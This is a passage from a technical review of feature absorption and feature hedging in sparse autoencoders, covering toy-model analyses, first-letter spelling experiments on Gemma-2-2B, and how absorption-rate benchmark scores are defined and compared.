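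Dorrell found that no pair among 3,700 sufficiently active latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small violated the condition. Absorption would produce this result, but the test is easy to pass because a few inputs on which the more specific latent fires alone can be enough to satisfy the condition. Satisfying it also doesn't guarantee that a solution is optimal.

Training could also settle on absorption without finding the best solution overall. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links the absorption pattern to partial minima of the training loss, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. In its example, one latent captures border collies and another captures the remaining three dog breeds.

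Evidence from Plascencia's SAEs seems to count against this, since they contained no merged features even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. But this result conflicts with the four-feature model less than it appears to. The child in each nested pair appeared on about one input in 1,024, compared with one in 20 in the toy model, so absorbing it would have had far less benefit. The criterion for a merger was also strict enough to exclude a latent that contained the parent, the child and a modest amount of a third feature. Because the criterion compared only directions, it could not show whether a parent's latent failed to fire when the child was present.

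### Partial absorption

Chanin and colleagues next relaxed the two unrealistic assumptions in their toy model, fixed strengths and perfect nesting. In one experiment the parent's strength varied around 1. In another, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. Both produced partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires when the child is present, but more weakly than it should. They give these sample activations:

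| Experiment | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Main latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first experiment, the absorbing latent fires at almost the same level whatever the parent's strength is, so it can't track changes in that strength. Chanin and colleagues explain the weak firing of the main latent as a correction that adds back the missing amount. The activations support this explanation. If the decoder direction has length 1, a latent that fires at 1.27 and writes 1 unit of the child must also write about 0.78 of the parent, because $\sqrt{1.27^2 - 1} \approx 0.78$. The main latent then supplies the other 0.22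 when the parent's strength is 1, and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75, the absorbing latent has already written slightly too much, and the main latent stays at zero because it can't subtract. When both strengths are 1, the two activations add up to 1.49, well below the 2 that separate latents would need.

The main latent therefore misses the parent only where the parent's strength is below about 0.78. How often this happens depends on the spread of the parent's strength, which the paper gives as a variance of 0.1 and the companion post gives as a standard deviation of 0.1. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, the main latent would fail to fire on about a quarter of the inputs with both features under the paper's figure, and on about 1.5% under the post's. The post's figure is more plausible, because writing too much of the parent on a quarter of these inputs would increase the reconstruction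 error by more than it could reduce the small L1 penalty.

In the second experiment the child sometimes appears without the parent, and absorption then causes reconstruction error. By the same arithmetic, the absorbing latent adds about 0.32 of the parent when both are present, but it still adds about 0.29 when the child appears alone. This error limits how far absorption goes. The main latent fires on every input that contains the parent, so its recall is intact, but its activation is a third too low when the child is also present. This makes the activation an unreliable measure of the concept's strength.

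In the companion post's version of this experiment, raising the L1 penalty coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 made the absorption complete, so the main latent no longer fired when both features were present. The absorbing latent fired at 1.40 on the pair and 0.70 on the child alone. If that latent points midway between the two features, as the value of 1.40 suggests, it reconstructs the child alone as half the child feature plus half the parent feature.

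### A hard limit on active latents

To test whether absorption depends on the L1 penalty, Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, which enforces sparsity with a limit $k$ instead. They used 12 perpendicular features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those. The other ten features each occurred independently on 15% of inputs. The SAE again showed clear absorption between the parent and the child.

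The paper's text gives the limit as $k = 2$, but a figure caption gives it as $k = 12$. If the SAE has one latent per feature, a limit of 12 would allow every latent to fire on every input, and there would be no sparsity pressure to explain the result. The stated rates also make 2 the more sensible reading. The average number of features present is

$$0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14,$$

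so separate latents would need slightly more than the limit allows. Full absorption saves one active latent on the 24% of inputs that contain both parent and child, which lowers the requirement to 1.90. In other words, the SAE can't reconstruct everything with the ideal latents but can do so with absorbed ones.

A limit on the number of active latents can also push an SAE towards absorption gradually, which a penalty on that number can't do. Suppose that only one latent may fire on an input containing both features, and that it is the child's. With the weights from the proof, the reconstruction misses $1 - \delta$ of the parent, so the squared error is $(1-\delta)^2$, and every increase in $\delta$ reduces it. If two latents may fire, the error is zero for every $\delta$, so increasing $\delta$ has no such benefit. The experiment therefore shows absorption in an SAE whose limit is about 7%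 below the true L0, but doesn't show what would happen at or above the true L0. Chanin and colleagues note that a $k$ too large for such a small SAE stops it from learning the correct features at all, which makes limits at or above the true L0 hard to test in a toy model.

### Any sparsity pressure, or too much of it

For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the evidence suggests that absorption can occur even when the SAE is not too sparse, so choosing a better L0 may not fix it. When nesting is perfect and strengths are fixed, absorption does not increase reconstruction error, so even a tiny penalty favours it. Dorrell's condition for nested latents likewise does not contain the penalty coefficient. In the four-feature model, the low L0 was a result of absorption, since the researchers set only the penalty coefficient.

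The incentive also remains when nesting is imperfect. For small $\delta$, the L1 saving is proportional to $\delta$, but the squared error when the child appears alone is proportional to $\delta^2$, so a small enough amount of absorption always lowers the loss. The size of the penalty determines how far absorption goes, as in the experiment where a larger coefficient turned partial absorption into full absorption.

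A penalty on the number of active latents has no minimum strength for perfectly nested features of fixed strength, because full absorption saves one active latent and adds no error. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, do derive a threshold for such a penalty, but they use "absorption" for a different event. In their model, each child's direction is a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$ that is unique to the child. When $k$ children are active, an SAE can use one latent per child, or a single latent for the parent that ignores the differences between children. The single latent has the lower loss once the coefficient reaches

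$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Above this value, the children collapse into the parent. Below it, each child's latent writes both the parent's direction and its own, which is absorption in the sense of Chanin and colleagues. A solution with a separate latent for the parent and one for each child's unique part would need $k + 1$ active latents instead of $k$, so it has a higher loss at any positive $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the two notions as the same, and staying below their threshold does not prevent absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense.

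For TopK-type SAEs, the incentive for absorption depends on whether the limit of $k$ active latents binds. In a toy model, it stops binding once $k$ exceeds the number of features present. An SAE trained on a language model nearly always leaves some reconstruction error, so if absorption lets one latent stay off, another can fire and reduce that error. The incentive could therefore persist even when $k$ matches the true L0, although this is inferred rather than measured.

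*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the closest available test. The benchmark has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which a child can occur only with its parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, a range that includes the true L0 of 34. The best F1 score at any L0 was about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97. Recall rose with L0, as it would if absorption became less common, but precision fell.

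Reaching the true L0 was not enough to recover the features. But the SAEs had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so they could not have given every feature its own latent. A shortage of latents makes an SAE mix correlated features, and the F1 score doesn't distinguish this mixing from absorption. A cleaner test would give the SAE as many latents as features, vary L0 from below the true value to above it, and count how often each parent's latent fails to fire when a child is present. Neither the toy model experiments nor SynthSAEBench included this test.

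## The first-letter experiments and the absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues chose a token's first letter as the concept for studying absorption in a language model. Nobody can list such a model's features, so they needed a concept that anyone could check on any token.

### Why spelling suits the test

A token's first letter is unambiguous, so a short program can label a model's entire vocabulary. With a complete list of words that start with S, recall is as easy to measure as precision. First-letter features also have many child features, since every word is a child of its first letter and SAEs often have latents that respond to a single word.

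The experiments also need a model that can name a token's first letter. A language model may not be able to, because it receives each token as an ID number rather than a string of letters. Chanin and colleagues did most of their work on Gemma-2-2B. Given ten examples in the prompt, it named the first letter accurately for tokens of every length, although it spelled out whole tokens less accurately as they got longer.

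Each prompt gives a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an incomplete line, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". All the words are single tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation at the word being spelled, "dog" in this example, rather than at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. They trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and ran their tests on the other 20%.

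They used all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, which cover every layer of the model at a range of L0 values. Replacing an activation with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction would itself change the model's output, so they added the reconstruction error back. The output then changes only when they alter a latent.

### Precision and recall of the letter latents

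For each letter, Chanin and colleagues took the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually only one or two latents stood out. Choosing the latent with a k-sparse probe at $k = 1$ gave nearly identical results. These latents seem to track letters, but no SAE did as well as the probes.

The kind of errors the letter latents made depended on the SAE's L0. At a low L0, they had high precision and low recall, so they rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many words with the right one. At a high L0, they had low precision and high recall. The average F1 score peaked in between, at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as the correct L0, because the peak differs between letters. Some letters did best at about 30 to 50, but rare ones such as Z did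 best at the lowest L0 available.

Absorption lowers recall but not precision, so it can explain the low recall in this pattern but not the low precision at high L0. Low recall alone doesn't prove absorption, since a latent that fires only on its strongest inputs would also miss words. To show absorption, one has to find another latent that supplies the missing letter information.

### The latent that misses "short"

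Chanin and colleagues found such a case in layer 3, in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt with several S-words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired there instead. The probe still detected the S in "short", and the model could spell the word.

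Latent 1085 doesn't look much like a spelling latent. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510, which must therefore be around 0.6. But it also fires about five times as strongly. (Latent 6510 is off on "short", so the comparison is presumably with its activation on other S-words.) If decoder directions have length 1, a latent adds its activation times its cosine similarity along the probe direction. Writing $a$ for the usual activation of latent 6510, the two contributions are

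$$\text{latent 6510 on a typical S-word:}\quad a \times 0.6 = 0.6a$$

$$\text{latent 1085 on "short":}\quad 5a \times 0.12 = 0.6a .$$

The two latents therefore write about the same amount of "starts with S".

The cosine similarity of 0.12 is much lower than in the toy model, where the absorbing latent had a similarity of 0.71 with the parent. That latent wrote equal amounts of parent and child because both features were given the same strength. A latent with a similarity of 0.12 writes about eight times as much in other directions as along the probe, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.12^2}/0.12 \approx 8.3$. Presumably the model represents much more about "short" than its first letter. The low similarity makes absorption easy to overlook, because a researcher who ranked the latents by similarity to the probe would see latent 6510 first and might never reach latent 1085.

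To see whether the model uses this small component, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents on "short" and measured

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l .$$

Here $g_l$ is the logit of letter $l$, the raw score that the model gives it as the next token, and $y$ is the correct letter. So $m$ is the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the 25 wrong letters. Ablating latent 1085 changed $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

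That result doesn't show which part of the latent mattered, since ablation deletes everything the latent writes. So Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and ablated only the remainder. The latent's cosine similarity with the probe direction is 0.12, which means the remainder has 99% of the original length, yet ablating it had almost no effect on the spelling answer. The model was therefore using the small part along the probe direction.

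This is strong evidence of absorption for one word in one SAE. It rules out the possibility that latent 6510 stayed off because the model doesn't represent the S in "short". But Chanin and colleagues picked the example by hand, so it can't show how common absorption is.

### Setting aside ordinary splitting

A count of such cases has to leave out harmless feature splitting. For example, the separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" mentioned earlier each miss the words that the other covers.

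Chanin and colleagues count a latent as part of a split if adding it to a k-sparse probe raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. They found that thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. For L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each latent after that raised it by less than 0.01. For N, no extra latent raised it by as much as 0.01. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

A latent for a single word doesn't pass this test, because one word among hundreds barely changes F1. Suppose the main latent has perfect precision and a recall of 80%, which gives an F1 of 0.889. Raising that by 0.03 requires a recall of about 85%, so a second latent must cover about another 5% of the letter's tokens to count as part of a split. If it covers less, it can count as an absorbing latent. Whether a latent is classed as harmless splitting or absorption therefore depends partly on how many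 tokens it covers.

### The absorption rate

With splits set aside, Chanin and colleagues count absorptions for each letter in an SAE as follows.

1. Train k-sparse probes on the latents and keep adding latents as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. The latents kept are the letter's main latents.
2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
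3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much ablating each latent would lower $m$. They use integrated gradients, a method that approximates the effects from the model's gradients.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of positive examples that the probe classifies correctly}} .$$

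Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting cases, and report that any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05, or any lead between 0.5 and 3.0, should work about as well. The lead matters more than the similarity threshold. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. By that estimate, roughly one random latent in nine would pass the similarity test. They describe this test as mainly a way to save computation by avoiding unnecessary ablations. Most of the absorbing latents they detected had similarities of about 0.05 to 0.15.

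An example shows how the steps fit together. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 test tokens that start with S, and the only main latent fires on 850 of them. The other 150 go on to the ablation step, which might give results like these:

| Missed token | Largest effect | Second-largest effect | Similarity of top latent | Absorption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
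| "silver" | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.11 | Yes |
| "sugar" | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.09 | No, the lead is only 0.6 |
| "seven" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | No, the similarity is too low |
| "salt" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | No, the lead is only 0.1 |

If 90 of the 150 tokens pass both tests, the absorption rate is 90/1,000, or 9%. The main latent misses 15% of the tokens that the probe gets right, so detected absorption accounts for 9 of those 15 percentage points. The other 6 points are unexplained, though some of those misses could still be absorption, as with "sugar", where two latents may have supplied the S together.

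### How the rate varies

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17, but it varied widely between letters.

Both trends fit the earlier explanation. The fewer latents an SAE may use, the more it gains by leaving one off, and a wider SAE has more latents for individual words that can absorb the letter. Raising L0 or narrowing the SAE reduces absorption, but a higher L0 also lowers the precision of the letter latents, and a narrower SAE reconstructs activations less well. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting width and sparsity can help but can't remove the problem.

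The details of the output measure have little effect on the absorption rate. In layers 0 to 3, the rates followed nearly the same curve whether the correct letter was compared with the highest-scoring wrong letter or with the average wrong letter. Using the average gave slightly lower rates.

To check whether absorption is peculiar to Gemma or to JumpReLU SAEs, they also trained SAEs on the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on both models and TopK SAEs on Llama only. The L1 SAEs had L0 values from 27 to 110 on Llama and from 25 to 50 on Qwen. Absorption appeared in all of them, including the TopK SAEs. There were too few SAEs to rank the designs, but the results show that absorption in language models doesn't depend on one way of enforcing sparsity.

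### What the rate misses

Chanin and colleagues consider the rate a conservative estimate, since they designed it to establish that absorption exists. It counts a case only if one latent clearly dominates, so it misses cases where two or three latents absorb a letter together. It also requires every main latent to be completely off, which excludes partial absorption.

The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model's attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in these layers, but this test can't detect it.

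The choice of main latents can also make the measured absorption rate too high. A k-sparse probe always returns a best latent, even if the SAE has no latent for the letter. Most of the letter's tokens would then count as misses, and latents for individual words might count as absorbing a feature that has no main latent. *Tree SAE* (2026), which uses the same first-letter set-up, guards against this by treating a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4.

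### Measuring absorption by projection

Ablation isn't the only way to find an absorbing latent. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues outline a version that measures how much of the probe direction each latent writes and compares it with how much the activation contains. If latent $i$ has activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and $p$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1, the latent's share is

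$$\frac{a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{x \cdot p} .$$

This method doesn't require the model to produce an answer, so it works at any layer and takes much less compute than ablation. It can also allow for several latents sharing the absorption and for main latents that fire weakly. But unlike ablation, it doesn't provide evidence that the model uses what the latent writes.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adopted this approach in *SAEBench*, a set of eight standard tests for SAEs. They had inspected cases by hand and found that in some SAEs most absorption involved a main latent that still fired weakly, several absorbing latents at once, or both. The original rate would have missed these cases.

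Their score for a token uses three totals. Let $M$ be the amount that the main latents write along the probe direction, $A$ the amount that the absorbing latents write, and $T = x \cdot p$ the amount in the activation itself. The token counts if the probe classifies it correctly, $M$ is less than $T$, and $A/T$ is at least some minimum. Its score is then

$$\frac{A}{A + M},$$

and otherwise it is zero. The score for the SAE is the average over all the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. (Karvonen and colleagues report 1 minus this number, so that a higher value is better.)

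*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports this fractional score and a stricter one for full absorption. Full absorption requires all the main latents to be off and one other latent to account for at least 40% of $T$, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025. This stricter score is defined much like the original absorption rate, but it uses projection instead of ablation.

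The toy models from the previous section show how the scores differ. In each case below, the input contains both parent and child at strength 1, and the probe is the parent's true direction:

| Toy experiment | Main latent writes | Absorbing latent writes | Fractional score | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect nesting, fixed strengths | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.78 | No |
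| Child sometimes alone | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.32 | No |

The fractional score also depends heavily on its settings, which differ between published descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues list a minimum share of 0, with no restriction on cosine similarity and no limit on the number of absorbing latents. Dalili and Mahdavi, who say they follow the benchmark's scoring rule, allow at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, and require them to write at least 40% of $T$ together. Under their settings, the last case in the table scores 0 because the absorbing latent writes only 32%.

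With no minimum similarity, accidental overlaps count as absorption. Suppose 100 latents fire equally strongly on a token and point in random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. About half of them would overlap positively with the probe, and those overlaps would add up to about 0.8 times the activation of one latent. That is more than latent 6510 contributes along the probe when it fires that strongly. But a minimum of 0.1 excludes much of the range from 0.05 to 0.15 in which Chanin and colleagues found most absorbing latents. Latent 1085, at 0.12, only just qualifies. Fractional scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

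### Where the trends hold

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly to compare them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Absorption again fell as L0 rose. More active latents would produce more accidental overlaps, so such overlaps probably don't dominate their scores. Absorption also increased with width, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The increase was small only for Matryoshka SAEs, a design meant to reduce absorption. The width trend continued in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. These tests included layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which is too late for the ablation method.

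Results on smaller models are less consistent. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M for absorption and other tests that rely on labelled concepts, and suggested that small models represent things like spelling less well. Dalili and Mahdavi tested SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, which is about the same size as Pythia-160M. These are their average first-letter scores over three seeds:

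| SAE | Score | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Fractional | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| TopK | Full | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| BatchTopK | Fractional | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| BatchTopK | Full | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |

Scores rise with L0 in three of the four rows, the opposite of the trend in Gemma. The exception is the full score for TopK SAEs, which is lower at the highest L0 than at the lowest. Width had no consistent effect. At an L0 of 60, as the width doubled from 12,288 latents to 24,576 and then 49,152, full absorption in TopK SAEs rose from 17.0% to 22.0% and then 25.5%, but in BatchTopK SAEs it fell from 20.7% to 14.8% and then rose to 19.0%.

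A weaker representation of spelling in GPT-2 Small might explain the difference, but the SAE designs, L0 ranges and scoring settings also differ, and nobody has isolated the cause. The claim that a higher L0 and a narrower SAE reduce absorption is well supported for the Gemma 2 models, where ablation and projection agree, but may not hold for every model.

In the table, full absorption at an L0 of 60 is higher than the fractional score, even though a fully absorbed token should have a fractional score of 1. This happens because full absorption counts absorbing latents with a similarity as low as 0.025, while the fractional score counts only those with a similarity of at least 0.1. In the TopK SAEs, latents between these two thresholds must account for at least 10 of the 22 percentage points of full absorption, so the stricter threshold excludes many cases in which the main latents are completely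 off.

The difference is reversed on a larger model, Mistral-7B. For a publicly available SAE with an L0 of 285, Dalili and Mahdavi measured a fractional score of 66.1% and full absorption of only 17.0%. Most of the absorption must therefore be partial or shared among several latents, which agrees with what Karvonen and colleagues found by manual inspection. A rate that counts only complete absorption by one dominant latent would miss most of this absorption.

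It is also unclear how noisy these scores are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six other SAEBench metrics and found two too unreliable to use. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality. In Dalili and Mahdavi's first-letter results for the SAEs in the table, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points. That is small compared with the differences between scores at different L0 values in most rows, but it is based on only three seeds.

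### From letters to other concepts

Spelling is a convenient but unusual test case. Outside a spelling task, a model may have little use for a word's first letter, so absorption might behave differently for concepts that matter more to the text.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) extends the first-letter experiments by using two-letter prefixes as child concepts, so that "starts with st" is a child of "starts with s". It includes only prefixes with at least 20 training tokens. In one of its examples, absorption affected 35% of a letter's tokens, far more than a latent for a single word could account for.

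Dalili and Mahdavi then tested for absorption in concepts based on meaning rather than spelling. They chose ten families of concepts, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They collected places where these words occur in ordinary text, trained a probe to detect each family in GPT-2 Small's activations, and scored absorption as they had for letters. In this version, "Monday" corresponds to "short" in the spelling experiments, and "weekday" to "starts with S".

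The scores were higher than on the first-letter test. At an L0 of 120, with 24,576 latents, the fractional score was 52.7% for TopK SAEs and 55.2% for BatchTopK SAEs, compared with 21.7% and 25.3% for letters. Full absorption was 25.0% and 29.6%. The exact values for TopK SAEs are unreliable because the results varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for the fractional score. But both designs also had fractional scores well above their first-letter scores at every other L0 and width tested.

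These high scores don't necessarily mean that absorption is worse for meaning than for spelling. The score relies on the SAE having main latents for the whole family, and some SAEs may have only a latent for each member. Suppose a family has 16 equally common members, each with its own perfect latent, and no latent for the whole family. Each added latent would raise the k-sparse probe's F1 by more than 0.03, so the probe would keep adding them until it reached its limit. If that limit is ten latents, as in the first-letter test, six members would be left over, and their latents could count as absorbing on 6/16, or 37.5%, of the examples.

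That would be ordinary feature splitting, since the family has no general latent that fails to fire. The same error is less likely for letters, because the SAEs usually have one or two latents that clearly match the letter. Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that some families, such as weekdays and months, occupy several dimensions in the model's activations, with their members arranged in a ring. If so, the family is not a single direction that a member's latent could absorb, and a high score may reflect an SAE dividing the ring among several latents. Separating these explanations would require checking that each SAE has a latent for the whole family, and then counting how often that latent fails to fire.

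## Correlated features mixed together when too few latents exist or may fire

Absorption needs at least two latents, one for the parent feature and one for the child. If a narrower SAE has no latent for the child, part of the child's direction gets mixed into the latents it does have. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use the term "feature hedging" for this blending of correlated features, which happens when an SAE has too few latents to represent each feature separately. The features must be correlated but need not be nested. Most features in a language model probably correlate with some others, and even very wide SAEs seem to miss features, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging in nearly every SAE trained on a language model.

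### One latent for two features

The simplest experiments use an SAE with a single latent and data with two features. The features are perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and each has strength 1 when present. Feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs. The experiments differ in how often feature 2 occurs with and without feature 1.

When the features are independent, the latent learns feature 1 correctly. The decoder bias, the constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, learns feature 2's direction with a length of 0.2. Feature 2 has a value of 1 on a fifth of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the constant that minimizes squared error is the average, 0.2.

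The same reasoning extends to correlated features, though the paper doesn't put it this way. Suppose the latent fires at 1 when feature 1 is present and stays off otherwise. The best guess for feature 2 is then $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ when the latent fires and $P(f_2 \mid \neg f_1)$ when it doesn't. The bias adds the second amount to every input, so the latent has to write the difference:

$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \neg f_1).$$

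| Relation between the features | Feature 2 given feature 1 | Feature 2 without feature 1 | Best amount of feature 2 in the latent | Amount in the trained latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None | Not needed |
| Feature 2 is a child of feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive | No |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive at a low penalty | Yes |
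| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative | No |

The calculation gives the correct sign in all four cases, but it leaves out the encoder, which also changes. In the parent-and-child case, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent's encoder and decoder directions both contained about a quarter as much of the child feature as of the parent. If the encoder includes some of the child, the latent fires more strongly when the child is present, which is when its output should be larger.

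To isolate the cause, they analysed a tied SAE, whose encoder and decoder share one direction, with a single latent and a parent-child pair. Write that direction as $l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, so that $\theta = 0$ is the correct latent for the parent. Let $p_{10}$ be the share of inputs with the parent alone and $p_{11}$ the share with both. Without biases, the average squared error works out to

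$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the error is $p_{11}$, because the SAE misses the child every time it occurs. Tilting the latent slightly towards the child lowers the second term by about $2p_{11}\theta$ and raises the first by only about $p_{10}\theta^2$, so a small enough tilt always reduces the error. With the toy experiment's rates, $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, the error falls from 0.050 to a minimum of 0.038 at $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$, close to the quarter measured in that experiment.

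Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for two other sets of rates. In the first, the parent occurred alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. In the second, they swapped those rates. Both times, the loss was lowest when the latent mixed the two features, and an L1 coefficient of 0.1 did not visibly move the minimum. At the second set of rates, where the parent occurs more often with the child than alone, the latent contains 85% as much of the child as of the parent according to the formula, so it would be hard to say which feature it represents.

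### When a stronger L1 penalty helps

A stronger L1 penalty helps prevent mixing only if mixing makes the latent fire on more inputs. With positively correlated features, feature 2 sometimes occurs without feature 1, and a latent whose encoder contains some of feature 2 would fire weakly on those inputs. The trained latent mixed the features at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but learned feature 1 correctly at 0.1.

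A child never occurs alone, so including it in the encoder doesn't add any firings. It makes the latent fire more strongly on inputs with both features, but in the tied SAE this adds only about $\lambda p_{11}\theta$ to the penalty, while reducing squared error by $2p_{11}\theta$. The coefficient $\lambda$ would have to be above 2 to prevent mixing, but then the best activation for a lone feature of strength 1 would be zero, so the latent would be useless. For anti-correlated features, the negative component in the encoder reduces firing if anything, so the penalty doesn't discourage mixing.

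Adding a latent works better. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even at the low penalty of 0.001. But for the parent and child features, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. The parent latent then has a negative component of the child feature in its encoder instead of a positive one, and its decoder direction becomes correct. Making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. The same trade-off applies to Matryoshka SAEs, which train narrow SAEs inside a wide one.

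### Hedging in language models

If an existing latent has mixed in part of a feature that lacks its own latent, adding a latent for that feature should remove the mixed-in part. Chanin and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, training them further, and measuring how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They compared each SAE with a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as width grew but stayed above the chance level even at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried.

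BatchTopK SAEs showed more of this movement than L1 SAEs. That fits the toy experiments, where the L1 penalty suppressed the mixing of positively correlated features. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had a much smaller effect than varying the width, although BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 did somewhat worse.

In one case study, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on HTML code that loads CSS stylesheets. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking stylesheets and other files. This looks like a parent latent losing part of its child feature's direction, as in the toy model.

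Chanin and colleagues attribute any such movement to hedging because absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged. But ordinary splitting could also contribute. If the new latent takes over the stylesheet cases, the old latent fires mostly on the other uses of "rel", and a different direction may reconstruct those best. So the movement is good evidence that narrow SAEs have less specific latents, but attributing all of it to hedging may overestimate the amount of hedging.

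### Enough latents, but too few allowed to fire

An SAE can have a latent for every feature but be limited to firing too few at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the resulting mixture of correlated features as a second form of hedging. Their small model has five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. They trained SAEs with five latents, using BatchTopK because it allows a fractional L0.

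At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features perfectly. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each also included some of feature 0, but none of the other three features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the same four latents included a negative amount of feature 0. They had initialized the L0 1.8 SAE at the correct solution, so training must have moved it away.

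The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and disappeared when the correlation was zero. It also grew as L0 fell, and at an L0 below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. The pattern held when the features overlapped slightly, as they would in a language model. Negative mixing may be more worrying than positive mixing, since most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

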